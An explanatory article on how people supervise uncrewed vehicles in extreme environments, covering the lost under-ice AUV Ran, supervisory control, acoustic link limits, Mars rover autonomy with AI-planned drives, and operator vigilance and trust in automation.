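# Transparency, oversight and monitoring of autonomous vehicles in extreme environments

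## What does it mean to supervise an uncrewed vehicle in an extreme environment?

An uncrewed vehicle operates on land, at sea, in the air or in space with no person aboard. Scientists, armies, mining companies and rescue services send them to places that would kill a person or that nobody can reach, such as the water under ice shelves, the deep ocean floor, collapsed tunnels, Mars and the air over battlefields. Nearly all still have an operator, a person elsewhere who sets the task and follows its progress as far as possible. The operator of a driverless taxi can usually look through its cameras and tell it to stop. In an extreme environment the operator may be able to do neither, and supervision then has to take other forms.

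### A dive beneath the Dotson Ice Shelf

Ran was a torpedo-shaped underwater vehicle, 7.5 metres long, that the University of Gothenburg in Sweden used for research. Early in 2022 it explored the cavity beneath the Dotson Ice Shelf, a floating sheet of ice some 250 to 400 metres thick in West Antarctica. Over 27 days it covered more than 1,000 kilometres in a series of dives and went as far as 17 kilometres into the cavity, according to the university's *A whole new view on glacier melting in Antarctica*.

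Most of the supervising took place before Ran went near the ice. *Swirls and scoops* (Wåhlin, Alley and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team first traced the ice front and the larger icebergs on recent satellite images to find safe spots for launch and recovery. The team then ran three preliminary missions close to the seabed, using an acoustic instrument that could measure how deep the ice reached from up to 1,000 metres away. It planned dives along the ice itself only after it had those depths. The route also had to suit the vehicle's navigation. Ran had no satellite signal under water, so it estimated its position from its own motion. To do this accurately, it had to measure its speed by sonar against a solid surface no more than 100 metres away. The team therefore programmed it to dive straight to the seabed, follow the seabed into the cavity, rise to the ice for the survey, and return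 the same way.

During a dive, Ran's operators could see and do almost nothing. Its acoustic link reached 2 to 3 kilometres, and satellite, radio and WiFi worked only at the surface, according to the University of Gothenburg's *Ran*. Travelling straight away from its ship at the cruising speed of 4 knots, or about 7.4 kilometres an hour, the vehicle would be out of a 3-kilometre range in 24 minutes. A dive could last 36 hours, and the operators spent the rest of it waiting. In the university's *AUV Ran brings answers to Doomsday Glacier history*, the expedition leader, oceanographer Anna Wåhlin, recalled a 2019 dive at the nearby Thwaites Glacier by saying, "We could barely breathe." That mission took 19 hours, according to *Rapid retreat of Thwaites Glacier in the pre-satellite era* (Graham, Wåhlin and colleagues, 2022).

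When Ran passed beneath a fracture in the Dotson ice, its upward-looking sonar sometimes lost the surface above. Wåhlin and colleagues found errors of up to 300 metres in the positions it had recorded, and nobody could know about these errors until the dive was over. They reduced the errors by recomputing the whole track from all the sensor records, including the satellite fixes from before the descent and after the ascent, and compared the result with fractures visible from space.

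In 2024 Ran returned to the area and, on the last planned dive of the expedition, did not appear at the rendezvous point. The University of Gothenburg's *Underwater vehicle gone missing under a glacier* reports that the icebreaker *Araon* broke off its journey home and the crew searched with acoustic equipment, helicopters and drones, without success. The university dates the loss to January, while the International Thwaites Glacier Collaboration, which names Dotson as the target of the dive, dates it to the first weekend of February. The cause remains unknown. "All we know is that something unexpected happened under the ice," Wåhlin said. The university has since ordered a successor, due this winter. Its article *Replacement for lost AUV Ran is on its way* lists more robust decision support for emergencies and better navigation as improvements, both of which matter most where no operator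 can reach the vehicle to help.

### What makes an environment extreme

Cold, depth and pressure do not by themselves make a vehicle hard to supervise. For oversight, an environment is extreme to the extent that it has five features:

- danger to people, so that nobody can go and look, or help
- poor sensing, which leaves vehicle and operator alike unsure of what is there
- weak, delayed or missing communication
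- difficult recovery, so that a small fault can cost the whole vehicle
- conditions outside the earlier experience of designers and operators

The *operational design domain* of an autonomous function is the set of conditions engineers designed it for. The *fallback* is the predefined safe behaviour that a vehicle adopts when it leaves those conditions or waits for a person. A driverless car can pull over, and an underwater vehicle in open water can usually drop a weight and float to the surface. If the underwater vehicle is beneath several hundred metres of ice, however, floating up only brings it to the underside of the ice. An extreme environment can thus take a vehicle out of its design domain and stop its fallback from working at the same time.

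Five kinds of setting recur in the research, and each combines the features differently.

| Setting | Danger to people | Sensing | Communication | Recovery | What may be new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep sea, under ice | Pressure, cold | Mostly by sound; no satellite positioning | Acoustic, slow, short in range | From a ship; hardly possible under thick ice | Unmapped terrain, shifting currents |
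| Underground | Rockfall, bad air, flooding | Darkness, dust; no satellite positioning | Rock blocks radio | On foot, through the same hazards | Unknown or altered passages |
| Space | No direct access at all | Often good, but nobody on site to check | Minutes of delay on Mars | None | Unfamiliar ground |
| Disaster sites | Collapse, fire, radiation | Smoke, rubble | Damaged networks, debris | Possible, at a risk to rescuers | The site no longer matches its maps |
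| Combat zones | Enemy fire | Camouflage, deception | Jamming | The enemy may get there first | An opponent who adapts |

Small differences within one row can matter more than the differences between rows. Ocean News & Technology's *Deep Venture AUV Reaches Full Ocean Depth In WHOI-JPL Collaboration* (2026) reports that Deep Venture, a new research vehicle from the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, can work at 11,000 metres, the full depth of the ocean. That is far deeper than Ran could go, but Deep Venture normally has open water above it, where it can surface and a ship can wait. Position relative to the ice matters just as much. In summer 2026, an expedition led by the British Antarctic Survey set out for Greenland to map the underwater face of a glacier with several underwater vehicles in formation. Marine Technology News' *Sonardyne USBL Systems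 Set Sail on Glacier Climate Mission* (2026) describes acoustic positioning systems on the ship and on a smaller boat for tracking the vehicles and controlling the formation. Although these are also polar waters, the vehicles work in front of the ice, so their operators have a chance of following them. Engineers are also trying to send data through the ice itself. *Researchers tune into Arctic under-ice sounds and test through-ice communication* (Gaines, 2026) describes a test in Alaska of a prototype modem that does this magnetically through lagoon ice.

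Even with better communication links, vehicles would still meet situations nobody had planned for. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) argues that designers typically build AI systems for uncertainty that statistics can represent, and that these systems do badly with surprises outside their modelling assumptions. The paper is about robots in critical infrastructure and reports no experiments, but its argument fits the case of Ran, whose makers and users had prepared for ice of unknown shape and lost the vehicle to something they have never identified.

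### Supervisory control

The standard idea of how a person can run a remote machine without steering it comes from undersea work. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms, with particular attention to "human supervisory control of semiautonomous systems". Divers were reaching their limits at the time. Remotely operated arms were clumsy, undersea jobs varied too much for fixed automation, and nobody could build a robot able to do them alone. The MIT group proposed adding a modest computer to the remote machine and keeping the person for planning and judgement.

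In supervisory control, a person directs an automated system without steering it continuously. The system has sensors, motors and a computer, and can run itself for short periods under restricted conditions. The person sets goals, plans the task, instructs the computer, monitors the result and, when needed, intervenes by taking direct control or changing the instructions.

An example from the MIT laboratory was an arm that takes a nut off a bolt. Under direct control, the operator makes every turn of the wrist by hand. Under supervisory control, the operator shows the arm where the nut is and enters a short program telling it to grip, turn half a circle and pull. If the arm then meets more than a set amount of resistance, the nut is still on, so the arm lets go, turns back and repeats. Otherwise, the nut is free and the arm stops. The operator can interrupt at any point by pulling the control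 stick. The fast loop of sensing and turning runs entirely at the remote end, so a slow link between operator and arm does much less harm than it would under direct control.

Ran is an extreme case of this scheme. Its operators planned and instructed the vehicle in detail before it went under the ice, but for most of a dive they could neither monitor it nor intervene. The original idea was that a vehicle would work unsupervised for "short periods", and Ran did so for a day and a half.

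The 1978 report is best known for its list of ten levels of automation, which runs from a human who does everything to a computer that does everything. A single level cannot describe a whole machine well, however, because autonomy can differ from function to function, as Firlej and Taeihagh (2020) point out in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*. A precision-guided munition moves and triggers by itself but does not choose its target, while the Samsung SGR-1 sentry gun detects targets but does not fire on its own. It is therefore more useful to ask what part the person plays in each function.

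### From remote driving to review afterwards

There are four main answers, and the easiest way to tell them apart is to ask what happens if the operator does nothing.

In *remote driving*, the operator steers continuously, and the vehicle has no course to follow without that input. When the operator *approves each action*, the vehicle proposes a step and does not take it until the operator agrees. When the operator *supervises by exception*, the vehicle carries on unless somebody stops it. When people only *review afterwards*, they examine the record after the vehicle has acted, so they can only change the next mission.

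Sharma and Pursiainen treat the distinction between approval and supervision by exception as the crucial one. A "human-in-the-loop" must consent before the system acts, while a "human-on-the-loop" watches and can override it. They recommend the first for decisions with grave consequences and the second for steady operation. They also allow for systems in which humans have no routine part, and for a "human-in-command" who sets goals, limits and escalation thresholds. A single system may switch between these modes or use several at once. In the Dotson dives, for example, people were in command beforehand, nobody was in the loop under the ice, and a thorough review followed on deck.

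A vehicle receives no commands whether its link has failed or its operator is silent. If it needs approval to act, it stops when it loses contact, which is safe on a quiet seabed but may be fatal in a burning building or under fire. If it is supervised by exception, it continues, and its supervisor has in effect agreed to everything it does until contact returns. Choosing between the two therefore partly means deciding what the vehicle should do without contact.

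An approval step does not guarantee that anyone has thought about the action. Firlej and Taeihagh quote a United States delegation to international talks on autonomous weapons, which said that an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button to approve strikes" exercises little judgement, if any. The delegation had an interest in saying so, because the United States preferred the term "judgment" to "control", which it found too restrictive. But the point applies to any vehicle whose requests arrive faster than a person can weigh them. Firlej and Taeihagh distinguish direct control, such as the power to override a machine's decision, from indirect control, which is the confidence people can have in its performance. People have only indirect control over a vehicle that is out of contact.

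### Monitoring, oversight and transparency

People in this field often use *monitoring*, *oversight* and *transparency* interchangeably. Monitoring is observing a vehicle's state and behaviour to notice problems. Oversight is monitoring with the authority and practical ability to intervene. Transparency is how well a system lets a person understand what it is doing, why, and what it will probably do next.

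*Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025) examined how twelve articles on safety-critical automation used the word "oversight" and found its meaning very close to that of "transparency". The paper still distinguishes the two, because oversight requires both the understanding that transparency gives the operator and the authority and ability to step in and reverse a faulty decision. Twelve articles, selected by keyword from a database the team had built for a broader review, are a weak basis for any claim about the field. But the distinction is sound, and the under-ice missions support it.

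While Ran was in the cavity, its team had a fair degree of transparency because they had written the route and knew why each leg was there and what should come next. But no data reached them, so they had no monitoring and therefore no oversight. When Ran missed its rendezvous in 2024, the crew noticed the problem, which is monitoring, but they could no longer do anything for the vehicle and did not understand what had happened to it. Oversight includes monitoring by definition, but it can exist without transparency. Suppose a vehicle still within acoustic range begins to circle for no apparent reason. The crew can order it to surface without knowing why it was circling. Saghafian and colleagues describe oversight as a step beyond transparency, and good oversight surely needs transparency as well as monitoring, since a person who understands nothing can only stop the machine, and may stop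 it at the wrong moment.

Transparency is a property of the system, and the corresponding state in the operator's mind is *situation awareness*, which the American human-factors researcher Mica Endsley divides into three levels. At the first level, the operator perceives the relevant facts; at the second, understands what they mean for the task; and at the third, anticipates what will happen next. An operator can fail at the first level by missing a falling battery reading, at the second by seeing it but not realising that the vehicle is now too far out to return, and at the third by realising this but misjudging how soon the power will run out.

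Before the Dotson dives, the team could work through all three levels in order. They used echoes to measure the depth of the ice, worked out how much room there was, and judged whether a route was safe. Once Ran was under the ice, they lost the first level because they received no new data. They still had a forecast, based on the programmed route and return time, but they could not correct it, and it became less reliable every hour. When Ran did not return on time, the team knew only that it was missing, not whether it was late, trapped or disabled, or where to search. Wåhlin compared the task to looking for a needle in a haystack "without even knowing where the haystack is".

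## What can an operator know when the link is slow or absent?

For most of each dive, Ran's operators received nothing. Operators of other vehicles usually receive some data, but it may be sparse or late, and they have to work out from it what the vehicle is doing now. How well they do this depends on the link's delay (the time a signal takes to arrive) and its data rate (the number of bits it carries per second).

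### How distance, water and rock limit a link

Delay is the main problem between planets. A radio signal takes between 4 and 24 minutes to travel between Mars and Earth, depending on the planets' positions, according to NASA's *Space Communications*. The reply takes just as long, so an operator who requests data from a rover waits at least 8 minutes and sometimes 48.

Sea water absorbs radio and light within tens of metres, so a vehicle further away than that has to communicate by sound. Sound travels through water at about 1,500 metres per second, some 200,000 times slower than radio through air, and it carries little data. *Hierarchical Edge Computing in SAGSIN* (2026) gives the usual acoustic rate as 1 to 10 kilobits per second, and notes that a link of several kilometres can need tens of watts, which a vehicle has to draw from its battery. Lower frequencies travel further but carry less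 data. According to *State-of-the-Art Underwater Vehicles and Technologies Enabling Smart Ocean* (2024), sound below 10 kilohertz can reach tens or even hundreds of kilometres at tens to hundreds of bits per second, and sound between 10 and 100 kilohertz reaches a few kilometres at kilobits per second.

Commercial acoustic modems reach at most 62.5 kilobits per second, according to *Above and Below* (2026). A field team may get about a thousandth of that. *Low-cost Multi-agent Fleet for Acoustic Cooperative Localization Research* (Durrant, Meyers and colleagues, 2025) describes small underwater vehicles whose modems exchange one 30-byte packet every four seconds, or 60 bits per second. Echoes interfere with the signal, messages collide, and some never arrive. Resending a lost message is slow too, because a sender 3 kilometres from the receiver must wait four seconds for an acknowledgement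 before it can tell that anything went wrong.

Rock blocks most radio signals, so in a mine or cave they travel along the open passages and fade at bends and rockfalls. A vehicle can lose a good link completely within a few metres, so underground robot teams often drop radio relays behind them as they advance.

An underwater vehicle can use a satellite link when it surfaces, but the link may be slow. Small vehicles commonly use the Iridium satellite network, which carries 2.4 kilobits per second. Thornton, Massot-Campos and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Over-Horizon Awareness of AUV Image Datasets over Low Communication Bandwidths*, needed about 20 seconds for each 2-kilobyte Iridium message. Faster services require antennas half a metre to two metres across, which are difficult to adapt for deep water.

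### How far a vehicle travels while it reports

Suppose an underwater vehicle is 3,500 metres from its operator and moves at 2.5 knots, or 1.29 metres per second. The time from the start of a transmission until the whole message has arrived is

t = d/c + L/R

where d is the distance, c the speed of sound in water, L the length of the message in bits and R the data rate. The vehicle meanwhile covers its speed multiplied by t.

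The example status message is the 28-byte one that Durrant and colleagues use for a vehicle's position, orientation, depth and a few warning flags. The example image is a colour photograph of 480 × 360 pixels from Lindzey, Jakuba and colleagues, in *CoExploration for Adaptive AUV Survey*, which takes up 3,632 bytes in a rough version and 20,997 in full. The faster of the two rates below, 13.9 kilobits per second, is the maximum of the modems that Robb, Scharff Willners and colleagues (2018) used in *A Natural Language Interface with Relayed Acoustic Communications*. The slower rate, 726 bits per second, is calculated from the 40 seconds that Lindzey and colleagues give for sending the rough photograph.

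| Message | Time at 13.9 kbit/s | Distance travelled | Time at 726 bit/s | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status, 28 bytes | 2.3 s | 3 m | 2.6 s | 3 m |
| Rough photograph | 4.4 s | 6 m | 42 s | 54 m |
| Full photograph | 14 s | 19 m | 234 s | 300 m |

Sound takes 2.3 seconds to cover the distance, which is almost all of the status message's delivery time, so a better modem would hardly speed it up. The data rate matters far more for the photograph, and compression can save minutes. The calculation also assumes that no packets are lost. Lindzey and colleagues cite an earlier test at sea in which a colour image of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels took 15 minutes to send because many packets were lost. By then, a vehicle travelling at 2.5 knots would be more than a kilometre from what the picture shows.

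### Accurate and out of date

The delay grows when a vehicle takes pictures faster than the link can carry them. Dang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *TriMedium*, simulated an underwater vehicle that sent images to shore through a surface gateway and an aerial drone. It took a new image every 12 seconds, but the acoustic link, at a maximum of 32 kilobits per second, needed about 31 seconds to carry each one, so the images queued. The delay between taking an image and receiving it on shore rose from 30 seconds for the first image to 205 seconds for the tenth.

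Every pixel of every image in that run was correct. Someone watching on shore would have seen a new, sharp picture about every half minute, with no sign that the scene was by then more than three minutes old. Unlike noise or gaps, a backlog does not alter the images, so an operator cannot tell from them that something is wrong with the data.

A backlog grows when each item takes longer to send than the interval before the next. Dang and colleagues removed the backlog by storing colours more coarsely and then compressing the images, which kept the delay at about 3 seconds throughout but left visible bands. For deciding whether to stop the vehicle, a banded image from 3 seconds ago is more useful than a perfect one from 3 minutes ago. A scientist measuring coral might prefer the perfect image, and can wait for it until the vehicle is back on deck.

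### Showing the age of data and predicting the present

The simplest remedy is to show how old each item is. The vehicle records when a sensor takes a reading and sends that time with it, and the display subtracts it from the current time. Using the time of arrival would hide the delay, because every new message would look current. Each item needs its own age because, in the example above, a position 3 seconds old could appear next to a photograph nearly four minutes old. An operator who assumed both showed the same moment would put an obstacle in the wrong place. The clocks at both ends also have to agree. *Semantic Communication for the Internet of Underwater Things* (2026) points out that this is harder to arrange under water, because the signals that would synchronise the clocks travel slowly and arrive late.

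Once the age of a position report is known, software can estimate where the vehicle is now. A common method is the Kalman filter, which combines a model of the motion with noisy measurements and gives more weight to whichever is more reliable. Dang and colleagues tested a filter that assumed constant speed and direction. When a report arrived, the filter corrected its estimate for the time of the measurement, then projected that estimate forward to the present. Its typical error was 0.52 metres, compared with 0.81 metres for a display that kept showing the last reported position.

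Then the simulation cut the relay for 15 seconds while the vehicle was turning. The filter kept predicting the old course, and its error averaged 3.25 metres, compared with 2.90 metres for the frozen position. Prediction had lost its advantage, but the difference is too small to rank the two methods, since the filter's results varied widely across the five runs and every run used the same path. A prediction extends what the vehicle was doing at last contact, so it fails when the vehicle does something new, which is when the operator most needs to know where it is.

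A display can avoid false precision by drawing the vehicle's possible location as an area instead of a point. Ignoring currents, a vehicle with top speed v must be within v × t of the position it reported t seconds ago. At 2.5 knots, this is 19 metres after 15 seconds and 4.6 kilometres after an hour. Knowing the planned route narrows the area, as long as the vehicle is still following the route.

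### Deciding what to send first

When the link is slow, somebody has to choose which data the operator gets. Lindzey and colleagues built a system that always sends the vehicle's status and commands first, then uses the remaining capacity for scientific data, starting with a coarse overview. The scientists on the ship can then ask for more detail on a particular area or photograph.

A team tested this in 2022 on NUI, a research vehicle of the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution, during five dives from the ship *Nautilus*. On one dive the team was looking for sunken cars. NUI mapped the seabed by sonar from 30 metres up, but the ship was well off to one side, and so much data went missing that the map was useless. The team had to bring NUI closer to the ship and send the map from there. It arrived in layers of increasing detail, from squares 16 metres wide down to 1 metre, and the cars became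 visible only at 2 metres. The operators then ordered a camera pass over one suspicious bump and requested a photograph from the moment when NUI should have crossed it. Something was just visible in one corner, so they requested earlier frames until they found the car in one. One requested photograph never arrived, probably because of a software fault.

With only the coarse overview, the operators would have missed the objects they were looking for. They found them because they knew what to request and were still able to request it.

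Thornton and colleagues leave more of the choice to software. In September 2023 their vehicle took 4,007 photographs (140 gigabytes) of a seagrass meadow off the south coast of England. After surfacing, it picked 1,500 at random and reduced each to 16 numbers describing its appearance. It sorted these into 16 groups and compressed the most typical photograph of each group to under 2 kilobytes. The summary was 102 kilobytes and took about 11 minutes to compute and 17 to send. People ashore labelled the 16 photographs, and a program used the labels to classify all 1,500 points on the map. Bare sand made up only 1.6 per cent of the images, but one of the 16 photographs showed it.

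This is a good way to learn what a seabed is generally like. It is less suited to finding a single anomaly, because the method favours typical images and some 2,500 photographs contributed nothing to the summary. Thornton and colleagues suggest that the same approach could send back anomalous images instead. Either way, someone must decide before the dive what counts as worth reporting.

### Relay vehicles and scheduled check-ins

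A relay vehicle can extend a link by receiving messages in one medium and passing them on in another. In a Scottish sea loch, Robb and colleagues used a small uncrewed boat to receive acoustic messages from an underwater vehicle and send them by WiFi to a control room ashore. The operator there could follow a seabed survey on a chart and ask about it through a chat interface called MIRIAM. The team had developed the software in a simulator that treated every vehicle as always reachable by WiFi, and the trials showed that the software could not cope properly when contact with a real vehicle came and went.

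A relay does not speed up the acoustic part of the route, and it adds another point of failure. When Dang and colleagues interrupted their simulated drone relay for 15 seconds, two of 32 batches of mapping data did not arrive. The underwater part of the map then covered 91.2 per cent of the reference points instead of 93.1. The map's average error did not rise, so checking accuracy alone would not have revealed the gap.

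When vehicles report on a schedule, an operator can learn of a possible failure from a missed report. In Durrant and colleagues' system, a lead vehicle calls the others one at a time and moves on if it gets no reply within four seconds. An operator listening through a separate acoustic beacon can see each vehicle's status and, so far, send only one acoustic command, which aborts the mission. With two vehicles in the rotation, a failure shows up within seconds. If the vehicles reported hourly, a failure could go unnoticed for an hour, and one missed report might only mean a lost packet.

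### Running a copy of the ship's software ashore

*Human-Automation Interaction for Autonomous Ships* (Porathe, 2021) proposes a more ambitious way to bridge a gap in the link. In this proposal, software on an uncrewed cargo ship decides how to steer and avoid traffic, and a remote operations centre ashore runs an exact copy of it. While the link works, both versions receive the same sensor readings and traffic information, so they should reach the same decisions. When the link fails, the operator loses the camera and radar images, but the copy continues from the last shared state and shows what the ship is probably doing. The copy may also receive the position signals that other vessels broadcast. The onboard software keeps control throughout and chooses the ship's fallback.

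Unlike a Kalman filter that assumes a straight course, such a copy could anticipate a turn if the reason for it was already in the data when contact ended. If a fishing boat appears a minute later and only the ship's own radar detects it, the ship will alter course while the copy continues straight. Porathe accepts that the simulation soon becomes outdated and recommends it only for short interruptions. The pandemic limited the proposal to desk research, without interviews or trials with operators, so nobody yet knows whether operators would remember that they were watching a simulation. The screen would need to make this obvious and show how long ago the last real data arrived.

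For a vehicle like Ran the idea has little to offer, since no readings reached the ship to keep a copy up to date.

### What the team could infer about Ran

Ran completed several dives under Thwaites Glacier in January 2024. The team then took it to Dotson to repeat the 2022 surveys and see how the ice had changed. Ran completed one repeat dive there but did not return from the next.

Ran probably vanished on 27 or 28 January. The University of Gothenburg's *Underwater unmanned vehicle missing under Doomsday Glacier* (2024) is dated Wednesday 31 January and places the loss "this weekend". The International Thwaites Glacier Collaboration gives the first weekend of February, which cannot be right because the university had already announced the loss. The headline's "Doomsday Glacier" is Thwaites, although Ran's last dive was under Dotson.

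The missed rendezvous did not show when Ran had run into difficulty, because a failure in the first hour would have looked the same from the ship as one in the last. The acoustic search found nothing, which could mean that Ran had lost power or that it was too far under the ice to be heard. Once the batteries must have run down, listening was no longer useful. The University of Gothenburg reported that Wåhlin suspected Ran had got into trouble and that something had then kept it from getting out. This is an informed guess, and a collision, a navigation error and a technical fault all remain possible.

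The detailed records that might have decided between them were on board. In 2022 the team could correct Ran's recorded track only because the vehicle came back with its sensor data. Review after a mission depends on recovering the data, so operators learn most about the missions that ended well.

Wåhlin later said that experience from more than 40 missions under ice had given the team confidence. That record is still compatible with considerable risk. If every mission carried a 7 per cent chance of losing the vehicle, independent of the others, a run of 40 successes would occur about one time in twenty. But Wåhlin also said after the loss that the team had known this was a likely end for Ran, and that she preferred it to having the vehicle gather dust in a garage. Before the launch, they had accepted that they might lose a vehicle bought with a grant of 38 million Swedish kronor.

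### How people supervise Perseverance

NASA's Perseverance rover normally reports back from Mars, but too late for anyone to steer it. On 10 December 2025 it drove 246 metres in two and a half hours, averaging about 1.6 metres a minute, according to NASA JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026). Mars was then 362 million kilometres away, and a signal took 20 minutes each way. If an image had shown a hazard and an engineer had immediately ordered a stop, the order would have reached the rover 40 minutes after it took the image, and about 66 metres further on.

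The team therefore checks its plan before sending any commands. Human planners study the terrain and the rover's condition and lay out waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart. According to NASA's account of the planning day, a note-taker records each day's decisions, and the reasons for them, for the next day's team. The engineers also run the commands through a simulation of the rover.

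Between the waypoints, the rover's navigation system, AutoNav, uses the onboard cameras to detect obstacles and choose a path around them. NASA JPL's *Autonomous Systems Help NASA's Perseverance Do More Science on Mars* reports that Perseverance crossed a boulder field half a kilometre wide in about a third of the time other NASA rovers would have needed. Planners set the general route, and AutoNav handled the detailed navigation.

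In Perseverance's first Martian year, AutoNav evaluated the ground for 88 per cent of the 17.7 kilometres the rover drove, according to *Autonomous robotics is driving Perseverance rover's progress on Mars*. The longest stretch without human review was 699.9 metres, which must have taken at least three days because the rover's best single day was 347.7 metres. IEEE Spectrum's *Perseverance Smashes Autonomous Driving Record on Mars* (2026) puts the autonomous share at about 90 per cent by the mission's 1,312th Martian day, against 6.2 per cent for the older rover Curiosity. *Proposing new path-planning metrics for operating rovers on Mars* describes how Curiosity stops and signals a fault when its software can find no safe path. Operators see the fault the following day, a delay that is safe for a rover on firm ground.

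In December 2025 the team also let an AI model, Anthropic's Claude, choose the waypoints for two drives, on the 8th and the 10th. People had always chosen them before. NASA reports that the model analysed orbital images and slope data, identified features such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and produced a continuous path. The engineers then ran the drive commands through their virtual replica of the rover, checking more than 500,000 variables, to make sure they were compatible with its flight software. Perseverance drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 on the second.

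NASA's account says that the AI planned the route without input from human route planners, and mentions no changes to the plan. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* says that engineers reviewed the plans and made minor changes. In a narrow corridor between sand ripples, ground-level pictures showed the ripples more clearly, and the rover's drivers divided the route more finely there than the model had. People very probably did adjust the route, because Anthropic supplied the model and has an interest in its success, which gives it little reason to invent corrections.

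The accounts also differ on what data the AI model had. NASA says it used the same imagery and data as human planners, while Anthropic says it had not seen the ground-level pictures. This matters for judging the review, because a reviewer who has only the AI model's data will find errors in its reasoning more easily than hazards the data doesn't show. A simulation tests the commands against a model of the rover and its surroundings, so it can also miss a hazard that the terrain model leaves out. At the ripples, the correction came from people who had a view of the ground that the AI model lacked.

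After a drive, Perseverance's team can replay what happened. NASA JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars* uses the rover's data to animate the paths it considered and the one it took. The drivers use the animation to understand why the rover chose that path, and can apply what they learn to the next plan. Ran's team could do the same after its 2022 dives, but not after its last dive.

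### When live intervention stops working

Whether a person can step in during a mission comes down to a comparison of times. Live intervention can prevent a particular harm only if

t(report) + t(decision) + t(command) < t(harm)

Here t(report) is the age of the information when it reaches the operator, t(decision) is the time the operator needs to notice, understand and choose, and t(command) is the time until the vehicle has received the order and acted on it. The last term, t(harm), is the time from when the sensors detect the danger until it is too late to avoid it.

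In the earlier example, the underwater vehicle is 3,500 metres away. If a status message is enough to reveal the problem and the operator decides in 10 seconds, the order to stop arrives after about 15 seconds, when the vehicle has travelled about 19 metres. That is soon enough if a rock wall is 50 metres ahead. If the operator needs the full photograph over the slower link, the vehicle will have travelled more than 300 metres before the order arrives, so it has to avoid the wall by itself.

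An operator may be able to respond in time to some dangers on a mission but not others. Engineers on Earth cannot stop Perseverance from hitting a rock a metre away, but they can respond to a wheel that wears out over months. Which dangers an operator can respond to also changes as the vehicle moves away or its link degrades. Oversight has to shift to limits set in advance for any danger that develops faster than the operator can receive a report and respond, and for every danger once contact is lost altogether.

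Such limits include the area the vehicle may enter, the clearance it must keep, the battery level at which it turns back and how long it may continue without contact. They also cover what it records and, where the link allows, which records it sends before entering a place it might not return from. The vehicle must have all these limits on board before the last reliable contact.

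## Why do operators miss failures, and how quickly can they take over?

Even with a fast link, an operator has to notice that something is wrong and work out what it is before acting. Both are hardest after hours without incident. In *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025) found that people supervising autonomous ships are liable to act unsafely mainly during handovers of control and in emergencies.

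Operators can miss a failure or respond badly to it because their attention fades, they lose track of the situation, they trust the automation too much, or they have forgotten how to do the job by hand. These problems often occur together but need different remedies. For example, a rest break restores attention but not a manual skill last used two years ago. Most of the evidence below comes from ships, roads and simulators. The same problems should occur under ice or in a mine, since they concern people, but the measured takeover times may not apply there.

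### Fading attention

During the Second World War, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth investigated why radar operators on anti-submarine patrols missed echoes late in a watch. In his laboratory test, volunteers watched a pointer move round a blank dial in equal steps, one per second, and pressed a key whenever it made a double step, which happened only about a dozen times in half an hour. Mackworth reported in 1948 that they missed about 15 per cent of the double steps in the first half-hour of a two-hour watch, and more than a quarter after that. Most of the decline in detection had appeared by the second half-hour.

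*Vigilance* is the ability to keep attending to something that rarely changes. When it declines, operators fail at perception, the first level of situation awareness. In her 1983 essay "Ironies of Automation", the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge concluded from Mackworth's work that even highly motivated people cannot effectively watch a nearly unchanging display for more than about half an hour. She argued that an automatic alarm therefore has to do the monitoring, and that somebody then has to notice when the alarm itself fails.

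Alarms also cover only the failures their designers anticipated. If an underwater vehicle's sonar locks on to the wrong surface and keeps returning plausible distances, the readings stay within limits, so no alarm sounds.

### Out of the control loop

People who watch an automated vehicle have to work out from the display what it is doing, while someone steering it would already know from having given the commands. Watchers can therefore fall behind even when they are fully awake. Researchers call this being *out of the loop*. In *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships*, Porathe (2023) describes the typical case, in which an alarm summons an operator to the workstation after a long idle period. Every reading may be on the screen, but the operator does not know how the ship got into this position or what the automation has already tried.

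Distance makes failures harder to notice. Lynch points out in *Investigating decision-making in human-machine teams* that remote operators lack the physical cues they would have had on board, so they depend more on the technical system. A helmsman can feel a ship begin to roll differently, but a remote operator learns of it only if a sensor measures the roll and the screen shows it.

In their work on remote operations centres for electric ferries, Man and Persson warn that operators supervising several vessels may attribute information about one to another, and so be confident in a clear picture of the wrong ship. Most of the evidence available to Man and Persson was conceptual or came from simulators.

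### Too much trust

Lynch, Banks and colleagues explain in *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* that operators who believe an automated system is more capable or reliable than it is may decide to watch it less closely. This over-reliance can occur even when operators are alert, because they may simply have better things to do. Their decision can be reasonable given what they have seen so far, but a good record in familiar conditions is weak evidence of how the vehicle will perform in conditions where it has never operated.

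In the best-known case, a Tesla Model S in Autopilot mode drove into a trailer crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, on 7 May 2016. According to Lynch and colleagues, Banks, Plant and Stanton used the crash to show how a mistaken mental picture of an automated system and its reliability can lead to a fatal accident. They held the manufacturer partly responsible because drivers need its help to form a correct picture.

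Alarms that clear quickly can also lead people to assume nothing is seriously wrong. Porathe describes a case on the crewed cruise ship *Viking Sky*. Between five and nine in the morning on 23 March 2019, its diesel generators set off 18 alarms for low lubricating oil. Crew in the engine control room acknowledged each one, and each cleared within seconds. The ship, with 1,373 people on board, continued into a storm off the Norwegian coast. That afternoon the generators shut down automatically to prevent damage, and by 13:58 the ship had no propulsion. By the time the crew restarted the engines about half an hour later, the ship had drifted to within a ship's length of running aground.

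Porathe mainly criticises the automation for stopping the engines to protect them without letting anyone decide whether this was a good place to stop. He also presumes that the engine crew did not realise the warnings could lead to a sudden shutdown. Eighteen alarms had already cleared by themselves, so the crew had little reason to expect one.

In her 2017 paper "From Here to Autonomy", Mica Endsley concluded that, in general, the more reliable automation becomes, the less likely its operators are to know what is going on when it fails, and the less able they are to take over. She called this the automation conundrum. When automation is reliable, operators see fewer failures, so they trust the system more and give their attention to other work.

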